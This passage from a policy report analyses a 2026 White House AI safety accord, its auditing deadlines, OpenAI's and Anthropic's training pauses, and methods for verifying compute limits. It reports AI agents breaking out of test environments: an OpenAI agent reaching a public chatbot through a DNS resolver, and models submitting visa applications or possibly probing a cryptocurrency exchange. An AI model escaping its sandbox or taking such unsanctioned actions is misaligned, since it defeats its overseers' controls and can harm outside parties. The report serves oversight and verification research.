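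By September, some AI executives, most prominently Anthropic's Dario Amodei, were calling for slower development, and OpenAI paused some of its training that month. Trump rejected limits on the technology. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that his vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. A voluntary agreement was therefore the most that the companies' critics could expect from the White House.

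Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote much of the accord. According to Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, the idea came from his conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before the signing. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and sent round a draft. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

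Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the other companies agreed to it. Their reasons are unclear. Both had signed the 2023 White House commitments and the EU's code of practice, so a general dislike of written promises is an unlikely explanation.

### The four commitments

The text takes up one page, with signatures on a second. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

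- Internal controls should monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends) during training and use. They should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work.
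- An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It should also make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They left open the possibility of turning the four commitments into law "over time", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties.

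Some companies were already doing part of what they promised. Anthropic, for example, could plausibly count its embedded evaluators from Accenture or METR as the external evaluator, in which case signing changed little for it. The promise was a bigger change for Meta and xAI, which had not publicly backed Illinois's audits.

### Five deadlines and four conditions

The accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. On 4 October, Trump announced that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would lead a task force on AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The table applies the first three conditions for a checkable promise, which are precise terms, evidence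 of a breach and access to that evidence.

| Promise | Deadline | Precision | What would reveal a breach | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Low, because a company could rename an existing team | Staff lists and job descriptions | The company |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | High for the hiring, low for the work | The lack of a signed contract | The company, and outsiders if it names the auditor |
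| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | High for the date, low for the contents | The lack of an announcement | Anyone |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | Low, because each company can decide what the minimum is | The lack of dated standards | The company, and the auditor if the company allows it |
| Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Low, because of "aim to" | The lack of minutes | The company, and the auditor if the company allows it |

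The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports that the companies must draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity, and publish a process for preventing models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. The roadmaps are the easiest promise to check because the companies have to announce them, but their value depends on what they contain. If a roadmap set a date for cutting every test environment off from the internet, for example, an auditor could later test whether the company had met it.

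The board meeting is the easiest promise to escape because companies agreed only to aim to hold one in January, so a company that tries and fails has still kept its promise. The News International describes the meeting as an obligation, but Stan's list, which comes from the White House's statement, doesn't present it as one.

The order of the deadlines creates another problem. A company must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to apply. Some auditors may spend January helping to write the standards and then judge a system they helped design. The board committee could also meet before the auditor has found anything, and would then have little to review except plans.

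All five promises only weakly meet the fourth condition, that a finding has consequences. The task force has shown some willingness to put pressure on companies. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. The task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But it has not announced a penalty for missing the December or January deadlines, and Semafor's report on those deadlines, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), still described the accord as "nonbinding".

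Existing law could penalize companies for lying. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and California's SB 53 forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risks. A company that announced an audit it had not commissioned could face penalties under either. A company that hired no auditor and said nothing about it would face much less legal risk, because the accord itself has no legal force.

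### An auditor without a fixed job

Outsiders can easily confirm that a company has hired an auditor if both the company and the auditor say so. They will learn much less about the audit itself, because the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor examines, when the work ends or what anyone must publish.

A company could keep the promise by hiring a consulting firm for four weeks to test the filters on a single public model, or by giving specialists a year with its unreleased models, internal records and staff.

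The audit is also narrow in scope. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended, and the company decides what the controls are meant to do. The audit is therefore closer to a compliance review than to a judgement of whether the controls are good enough.

The summer's incidents show why that matters. An auditor who checked Anthropic's test environments against their intended design should have noticed that they were open to the internet. At OpenAI, the models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, according to the technology blog Techdirt. An auditor who checked only that OpenAI had set up the environment as planned could have approved it. To find that weakness, someone would have had to attack the environment or ask whether it was strong enough for models this good at hacking.

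Avani Desai, chief executive of the security-assessment firm Schellman, calls the missing rules a critical gap. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, and that customers might mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for approval of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and independent reviews of the auditors' work.

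Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits and would gain from rules that favoured them. Anyone can check her criticism of the accord against the text, which lacks these rules. Her remedy needs more scrutiny. Accreditation could exclude careless auditors, but it could also favour established assessment firms over groups such as METR, which know more about the models. Desai acknowledges that technical evaluators and assurance firms have different skills and that an audit needs both.

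A company could fill much of the gap itself by publishing the auditor's name, the questions in the contract, the date the work ends and what the auditor is free to publish. This would expose no technical secrets, but it would reduce the company's flexibility, because outsiders would notice if the company later narrowed the audit or ended it early.

Companies give up very little under the accord as it stands. They don't have to delay a release for the auditor, and they can choose a firm they trust with their secrets. They also keep most of their deniability, because the findings go to their own directors. This may help explain why companies with safety records as different as Anthropic's and xAI's made the same promise. Because both signed, customers can't use the signatures to tell them apart.

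### A first step, or a replacement for law

Supporters of the accord can point to its speed. The companies went from a dinner conversation to a signed text in about a week, and later agreed to hire auditors a year before Illinois will require it. But the auditors could still take a long time to report, and an audit under the accord that never ended would produce nothing.

A short, general text is also easier to adapt than a law. Johnson told reporters that technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House report on AI. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including the freedom to develop better safety methods. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" but said it left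 questions unanswered.

Zuckerberg and Amodei both described the accord as a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as closer to finished. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The December deadlines support Zuckerberg and Amodei's view because they added one thing the original text lacked, and rules on what auditors examine and publish would support it more.

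Critics doubt that self-policing can work. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, said it was crucial that the companies' intentions matched the public interest, because incidents would have greater consequences as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. He is right that the accord doesn't change the race, since a developer that delays a release after finding a serious problem can still lose customers to a rival that goes ahead. But he goes too far in dismissing everything short of law, because a competent auditor could have found Anthropic's open test environments even without power to punish the company.

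### Companies that want more than the accord

Some of the companies had already supported more demanding checks. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body to test frontier models. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release.

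A standards body could give every developer the same tests and stop them from shopping for a lenient auditor. But it would resemble FINRA only superficially if developers could leave, because stockbrokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA. If developers also funded and ran the body, they could set easy tests.

OpenAI has gone further by backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development work. This is close to what Amodei promised Anthropic would do voluntarily. Embedded evaluators would see much more than an auditor who visits once, and under the act a developer could no longer end the arrangement whenever it liked. Another federal proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, also covers independent verification.

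Elon Musk suggested that developers test one another's models before release, and named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies". Rivals have the expertise to find faults and a strong incentive to look for them. But developers most want to protect their secrets from rivals, and a rival could use a safety objection to delay a competitor. Microsoft has instead called for compulsory government testing, so its absence from the accord doesn't mean that it opposes outside checks.

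Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, warned that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" on their own. She said they also need measurement standards, a way to report failed checks to the right people, and rules that make companies fix what the checks find. The accord covers part of this, because the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes problems. But the committee's directors answer to the company, which would lose money if the fixes caused delays.

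### Why companies accept or request checks

Fear of another incident is the simplest explanation for the accord. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently disclosed testing incidents, and the accord refers directly to models that hack or access systems in unintended ways. The companies probably wouldn't have chosen those words without the events of the summer.

But incidents can't explain all the support for outside checks. OpenAI and Anthropic had backed Illinois's audits by May, two months before the Hugging Face breach. CNN reported that talks about a standards body also began before the safety scares of early September. The incidents probably made outside checks more urgent for these companies and brought in others that had shown less interest.

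Liability gives companies another reason to want an auditor. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that the law on AI break-ins is unsettled because hacking law assumes a person intended the break-in. In August, a federal appeals court that covers California ruled that when an AI agent gets into a computer, a person is doing the "accessing" under federal hacking law. Techdirt notes that the hard part is working out which person. That uncertainty makes a record of outside checks more valuable to a developer that could face hacking claims.

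On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the breach. A written warning from an outside auditor would be even harder to explain away, so liability gives a company a reason to seek a favourable report, but not necessarily to ask an auditor difficult questions.

Investors may add to the pressure. In the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of catastrophic risks from its technology. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". Both companies have a commercial reason to reassure investors, who would be more justified in believing an outside auditor than the companies themselves. But there is no public evidence that investors asked for the accord.

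Some companies may have signed to avoid stricter law. The best evidence is Meta, which lobbied against SB 53 and refused to sign the EU's code. Signing the code would have committed it to giving a regulator unredacted safety reports. A year later its chief executive drafted an accord under which a company picks its own auditor and reports to its own board. Meta may have changed its mind about outside checks because of its August incident, but the contrast between the code and the accord suggests it still objects to checks it can't control.

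Companies faced little prospect of a federal law in September, since Trump opposed one and Johnson described agreement in Congress as "elusive". State laws were a more immediate concern, but the accord doesn't override them or excuse anyone from Illinois's audits. The accord is therefore useful to a company that opposes regulation mostly as an argument against new laws.

Fear of incidents or lawsuits can't easily explain why OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, which would replace a voluntary promise with a legal duty. A company with only that fear could hire embedded evaluators without waiting for a law. Supporting a law makes more sense if the company also cares about what its rivals have to do.

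Suppose, in invented units, that embedded evaluators bring a developer benefits of 4. If it is the only one to accept them, it also suffers losses of 6, mostly because its rivals release models while it waits for the evaluators to finish. It would be 2 worse off, so it refuses. If the law delays every developer equally, the losses might fall to 3, and the developer would gain 1 by supporting the law. The accord provides only part of the benefit of an equal delay, because it sets no common standard and leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers.

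A less flattering version of the same explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic, as with Illinois's audits, may expect a law to cost them less than their competitors. Smaller developers could suffer most. Desai warns that audits too expensive for small firms would leave gaps in the market.

The companies' next moves should help to distinguish these motives. If a signatory cites its new auditor as a reason to reject the FRONTIER Act, it will look more likely to have signed to avoid legislation. If OpenAI keeps supporting the bill after legislators add penalties, or a duty to publish what the evaluators find, it will be harder to argue that the company only wanted to look as if it were being checked.

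## Checking a pause or a limit on training

When OpenAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026, it had temporarily stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The accord didn't require this, and outsiders had almost no way to confirm it. A company that pauses training produces nothing new for them to inspect, and it owns the computers whose records would show the pause.

### OpenAI's two pauses

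The September pause began after an AI agent in training got onto the internet on 20 September. The agent was working on a search task and should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the agent used a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numeric addresses, to send queries to a public chatbot.

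OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as inference (running a trained model) with tools, according to the company statement in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked the system again to look for other gaps. Training resumed on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

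An earlier pause followed the Hugging Face breach. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Kahn dates the start to late July, and OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, after it had ended. The company also halted research jobs that could run code or reach the internet, then restarted them one at a time. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while smaller runs continued.

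OpenAI disclosed more about why it paused than about what had stopped. Its September statement covered inference with tools, while Micah Carroll, who leads its preparation for AI that improves itself, wrote that "all inference" for the most capable models had stopped. If Carroll was right, employees could not even ask one of these models a question. Neither description identifies the models. It is also unclear when the wider pause began. OpenAI stopped one run first and decided on the wider pause later, before it published its account on 25 September, so most of the work may have stopped for less than the full 12 days.

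Outsiders had a better chance of confirming the escape than the pause, because an escaped agent can leave traces on other people's computers, while stopping a training run does not. The agent's queries went to a public chatbot, whose operator might have a record of them. The research firm Transluce said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to Fortune's questions about this.

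OpenAI's admission that its controls had failed is easy to believe because it was embarrassing. Its account of the pause needs more evidence, since a company facing criticism and lawsuits benefits from appearing to have stopped everything dangerous. It probably did stop a good deal. In August it said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", though nobody outside the company could measure those delays.

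OpenAI also judged whether it had met its own condition for resuming. Three days before it restarted, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which recommends requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. An auditor could ask for the document that justified the restart, check that it predates 1 October, and compare it with the results of the new attacks and the logs of when each job stopped and started. Those records would settle most questions about the pause without revealing how OpenAI trains its models.

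OpenAI's rivals did not join its August pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by arguing that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. By then, all the frontier companies had signed a letter in favour of "pacing" development, a term that does not commit them to a particular speed.

### Anthropic's waiting period

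In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed three steps for pacing AI development. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has since done. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei called the evaluators the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable, and acknowledged that verifying a global agreement would be a challenge.

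On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but reported two voluntary steps. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. The company would also wait 14 days before using certain new models to help develop more capable ones.

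The six-week delay is hard to verify because it is measured against what Anthropic had planned. An evaluator would need a dated plan showing when pretraining would otherwise have begun, and evidence that Anthropic delayed it for safety and not because, for instance, chips arrived late. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the company had gone public less than two weeks earlier. Shareholders might now sue over a false statement about its next model, so outsiders have slightly more reason to believe what Anthropic says about the delay.

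The waiting period is easier to check. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the full promise, which applies "after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" and bars Anthropic from using that model in research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". An embedded evaluator could search the usage logs from the 14 days after training ended for jobs submitted by research teams.

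The logs would still leave some disputes unresolved. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and training may have no obvious last day if the company keeps adjusting a model. Much research also serves both safety and capabilities. If an employee used the new model on day five to speed up a program that runs both safety tests and training, the evaluators would have to decide what the work was for. Anthropic could reduce these disputes by naming each model the wait covers, announcing the start date to the evaluators, and blocking access by default for teams that work on capabilities.

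Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate what these measures would achieve.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
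| 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every improvement | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued in the meantime. He thinks this estimate is somewhat too low. All the estimates are very uncertain, and they come from a group that wants AI research to pause as soon as possible. But they suggest that an evaluator could confirm that a company had delayed a run for exactly six weeks and learn almost nothing about whether AI was advancing more slowly.

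Häggström considers a 14-day wait so short that he could hardly find words for it. Lifland is less critical, partly because even a short wait lets companies practise the technique. It would also let evaluators practise while a mistake would do the company little harm.

### A limit on how well models predict

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on levels of pretraining loss that they would not go below until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

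Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word), the tester records the probability p that the model had given to the one that actually came next:

loss = average of −log(p), and perplexity = e^loss

where log is the natural logarithm. If a model always gives the right word a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing at random among four words. At one half, its perplexity falls to 2. Lower is better, and a limit would forbid companies from training a model below a certain figure.

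OpenAI published figures for 13 models to support the idea. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI measured the loss on its private code, so outsiders can analyse the trend but cannot repeat the measurement or apply it to a competitor's model.

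A shared test could solve that problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could create one fairly easily. They are more worried about cheating. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text because it gives zero probability to words containing that letter. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. These checks would expose some of the secrets developers guard most closely.

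Even an honest measurement of pretraining loss would miss much of what makes a model capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Anthropic published its own loss figures in reply to Pachocki. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praised the measure as a research tool but warned that a limit based on it would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the waiting time to discover better ways of training.

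Larsen and colleagues call such unused discoveries an overhang. If a company spends six months finding better methods and the limit then rises, the company can use them all at once and make up much of the lost time. Thieves could also steal the methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because a temporary delay has some value and a weak standard can improve, but they point out that Pachocki did not say who would judge compliance.

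### How much computing a pause gives up

A limit on training compute avoids the argument about what a model can do and counts the work that went into it. The count depends on how many chips a company uses, for how long, and how fast they work:

operations = chips × seconds × useful operations per second per chip

If each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, takes 2.5×10^11 seconds of chip time. That is about 2.9 million chip-days, or about 29 days on 100,000 chips. Idling those chips for 12 days means about 4×10^25 fewer operations, or two-fifths of the run.

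The chips' speed is the least reliable figure in this calculation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, gives Nvidia's H800 chip a peak speed of 9.89×10^14 operations a second. It assumes that training achieves only 15% to 35% of that peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The example above assumes about 40%.

| Share of peak speed | Chip-days for 10^26 operations | Time on 100,000 chips | Operations given up in 12 idle days |
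|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7.8 million | 78 days | 1.5×10^25 |
| 35% | 3.3 million | 33 days | 3.6×10^25 |
| About 40% | 2.9 million | 29 days | 4.1×10^25 |

An inspector who knew exactly how many chips a company had used, and for how long, could be wrong by a factor of more than two about the size of a training run. The size of OpenAI's pause is even less certain, because the company did not disclose how many chips stood idle or whether it used them for other work.

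It is harder to check that a company has moved its chips from training to other work than to check that it has stopped using them. An idle chip uses much less electricity than a busy one, gives off less heat and exchanges little data with other chips. Suppose 100,000 chips each drew 1 kilowatt when busy and 0.2 kilowatts when idle. A full stop would cut the site's demand from 100 megawatts to 20, and anyone with access to the electricity meter would notice. But if the company switched the chips from training a forbidden model to answering customers' questions, the meter reading might hardly change, and the inspector would need some other way to find out what the chips were calculating.

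OpenAI's pause was this difficult kind, because it covered only the most capable models and allowed other work to continue. A meter on the company's total computing power would not have helped either. Epoch AI puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of it at the end of 2025. These figures suggest that OpenAI had the equivalent of 2 to 3 million H100s. Stopping 100,000 of them would reduce the company's total by 3% to 5%, which an ordinary change in customer demand could hide.

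### When powerful models need less compute

Counting operations is useful only if dangerous models need a lot of them. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. An Anthropic cofounder clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

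Estimators make mistakes because developers disclose little. Epoch AI can work out a run's compute fairly directly when a company publishes the type and number of chips and how long they ran. When it doesn't, estimators have to infer these details from typical training runs or from what the company could probably afford. One contributor to the LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov, had guessed that Anthropic trained some of its Opus models on the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips, but he halved that number after the announcement.

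Anthropic had corrected outsiders before. In March 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a professor whom Anthropic had told that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model. In both cases Anthropic chose to disclose the answer, and the public had to take its word for it. The company could now have the claim checked. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how it divides its compute and says embedded evaluators will monitor such figures.

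The statement is a problem for laws as well as for voluntary limits. A company that built powerful models but trained none with 10^26 operations or more would escape the laws in California and Illinois. Anthropic itself has published a framework to comply with California's law, and the word "most" in the statement leaves room for larger models. The EU's presumption starts at 10^25 operations, so it covers more models, but it also weakens as training methods improve. Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 do about three times as much with the same compute. If so, a model that used to need 3×10^26 operations now needs 10^26, and a fixed limit would no longer cover it.

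Even before this, compute was an imperfect measure of progress. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, a less advanced model. A cap on training compute at GPT-4.5's level would not have affected GPT-5.

The first poster in the thread called Anthropic's statement really bad news for international agreements that rely on counting compute, because a small secret project could do more than the agreements' designers had assumed. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need, and that the largest models may well exceed 10^26. He is right that the statement doesn't make compute irrelevant, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But any limit would have to be lowered regularly, and it would need to define an operation. Chips work faster when they store numbers less precisely, so a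 company could report very different totals for equally useful training unless the rule specified how to count low-precision arithmetic.

### Six layers of checks

Checking any limit on training requires establishing what a company's chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes how countries that distrust each other might do this. Inspectors would have to confirm that the work a company or country declares is genuine and follows the rules, and that no work at known or hidden data centres goes undeclared.

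The paper proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so that a cheater who gets past one may still be caught by another.

| Layer | How it would work | What it depends on | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep protected records of their work for confidential analysis | Trustworthy chip designs and suppliers | Some features are common, but full verification needs new research and perhaps new chips |
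| Network taps | Devices that both sides have inspected copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Nobody tampering with the taps or disguising the data | Inspectors could add some versions to existing chips, but the analysis is unsolved |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Trusted computers repeat part of the declared work, and sensors check that the total adds up | Good estimates of how much power each kind of work needs | Needs new sensors, secure computers and research |
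| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately | Enough people knowing, and some being willing to speak | Simple and available now |
| Interviews | Inspectors compare employees' accounts and look for contradictions | Accomplices being unable to lie consistently | Simple and available now |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence through informants, hacking and intercepted signals | The agency's skill, and others believing its findings | Countries already do this |

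Parts of the bottom half of the table are already in place at some companies. California's law protects certain employees who report dangers, and evaluators inside Anthropic can talk to its staff. Baker and colleagues list unsolved research problems for the hardware layers, and expect that cheats could get around these layers until researchers make substantial progress.

The layer with power meters could let inspectors check how a company uses its chips without reading its code. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips at a site and declares that, during a 12-day pause, they spent 1 million chip-days serving customers and were idle for the remaining 200,000. A computer that neither side can secretly alter repeats randomly chosen pieces of the declared work and checks that the results match. The inspectors then estimate how much electricity the declared work should have used and compare that estimate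 with the meter reading.

If the meter records 1.15 million chip-days of work, 150,000 are unexplained. At the speed assumed earlier, that is enough for about 5×10^24 operations, or a twentieth of a 10^26-operation run. The owner might have an innocent explanation, such as inefficient software, but would have to provide it.

Small measurement errors matter more over longer periods. If the sensors and estimates could be wrong by 5%, a company could hide the work of 5,000 of its 100,000 chips. Over a year, those chips could perform about 6×10^25 operations, more than half of a 10^26 training run. To catch a company that cheats slowly, inspectors would need better measurements or another source of evidence. Employees are a good candidate, because a year-long secret project needs people to run it.

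Baker and colleagues designed these checks for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The checks would suit a limit on a major training run better than a 12-day pause, which might end before inspectors agree on what to install. Baker and colleagues also warn that proving a company stayed below a limit on the number of operations does not prove that the limit was sensible.

### Attestation by secure hardware

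The chip-based layer relies on attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about what code and data it ran. The process has four steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check its signatures.
2. When the chip starts, it accepts only approved system software. This is called secure boot.
3. The chip calculates a short fingerprint of the program and data it loads. Changing even one character would change the fingerprint.
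4. The chip signs the fingerprint and the program's result, and the inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program both sides agreed on.

For a training limit, the agreed program could train the model, count the operations and stop at the maximum. A feature called confidential computing keeps the model and data encrypted in the chip's memory, so the inspector receives the count without seeing either.

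The signature shows that a particular chip ran a particular program, but not that the program was a good one or that the company didn't use its other chips. A developer could run an attested training job that stopped at the limit, then continue training a copy of the model in another building. To rule that out, inspectors need a list of the company's chips and some account of what every large group of them did. The power meters or network taps could provide that account.

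Attestation also depends on trusting the manufacturer. If it kept copies of the secret keys, or a government made it build in a weakness, someone could forge the signatures. An American auditor checking an American company may accept that risk, but China would find it much less acceptable if the chips came from an American supplier, which is why Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with this layer. To address this, researchers would have to find ways to compare a finished chip with its published design.

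Some chips already have secure boot and confidential computing because customers want protection from hackers. Using those features to prove something to an inspector is quite different. When OpenAI described its August pause, it reported stronger isolation between its systems and continuous monitoring of its models, but it offered outsiders no signed record from its hardware.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

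Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to rely on a chip manufacturer. The developer first publishes a commitment, a value that ties it to one specific model without revealing that model. It then runs the agreed calculation and turns each step into a system of equations that has a solution only if the work was correct. It uses these equations to produce a short proof that an inspector can check quickly. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the inspector learns that the calculation was done correctly but nothing else about the model.

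Such a proof could show that the sealed model earned a certain score on a test, or that a training program with a fixed number of steps produced the model. It is reliable only if the underlying mathematics is secure and the equations correctly describe the program. Like attestation, it covers only the work the developer chooses to prove, so it would not reveal an undeclared training run.

The obstacle is that making the proof takes far more computation than the original work. If it took 1,000 times as much, a hypothetical figure, a training run that needed 29 days on 100,000 chips would need 29,000 days on the same chips to prove, or about 79 years. Even at ten times as much, the proof would take nearly ten months. This rules out proving a whole frontier training run, although developers might prove small, important parts of a calculation. Repeating a random sample of the work on a secure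 computer takes much less computation but gives weaker evidence.

| Method | What an inspector could learn | What stays secret | Whom or what the inspector must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Whether training jobs stopped, and why they restarted | Whatever the evaluators agree not to publish | The evaluators and the records they see |
| Power meters and repeated samples | Whether declared work accounts for the chips' activity | The model and code, if the analysis takes place on a secure computer | The sensors, the estimates and the secure computer |
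| Attestation | Which program a particular chip ran | The model and data | The chip's design and manufacturer |
| Cryptographic proof | Whether a particular calculation was correct | The model and data | The mathematics and the equations |

For a short pause at one company, the method in the first row is the most practical today. Evaluators with access to OpenAI's job records could have confirmed within hours when each run stopped. The other three methods matter more between rivals that would never let each other's inspectors read internal records, such as the United States and China.

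### Costs that remain when secrets are safe

Better technology could remove much of the conflict between checking and secrecy. A developer that can prove how many operations it used, without showing its code, has less reason to say that inspection would help its competitors. But a verified count would still reveal to rivals how efficiently the company trains its models, as Anthropic's statement in December did, and inspectors who handle network taps could misuse them. Baker and colleagues warn that checks could also concentrate information and power. They suggest limiting checks to the largest uses of compute and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

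Secrecy technology would not shorten the pause itself. If OpenAI had idled 100,000 chips for 12 days, at a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour, it would have wasted about $58 million of computing time. The delay could hurt the company more than that waste. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can reduce the waste by using the chips for other work, but this makes the pause harder to check.

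Checking can make a pause even less flexible. A company that pauses privately can restart a run when it finds a harmless explanation for an alarm, or change which models the pause covers. Once it has agreed with an inspector on a list of models, a program and a condition for resuming, it has to renegotiate to do either. This constraint is much of what makes the promise valuable to outsiders, but it could do harm if the condition were wrong, for example by keeping a company from training the model it needed to test a new safeguard.

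As with embedded evaluators, slowing down hurts a developer less if its rivals slow down too, so each developer would accept a longer pause if it could see that the others had stopped. So far, OpenAI has paused and Anthropic has delayed a training run, but each acted without the other, and neither could check what the other had done.

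## Voluntary codes and compulsory checks in other industries

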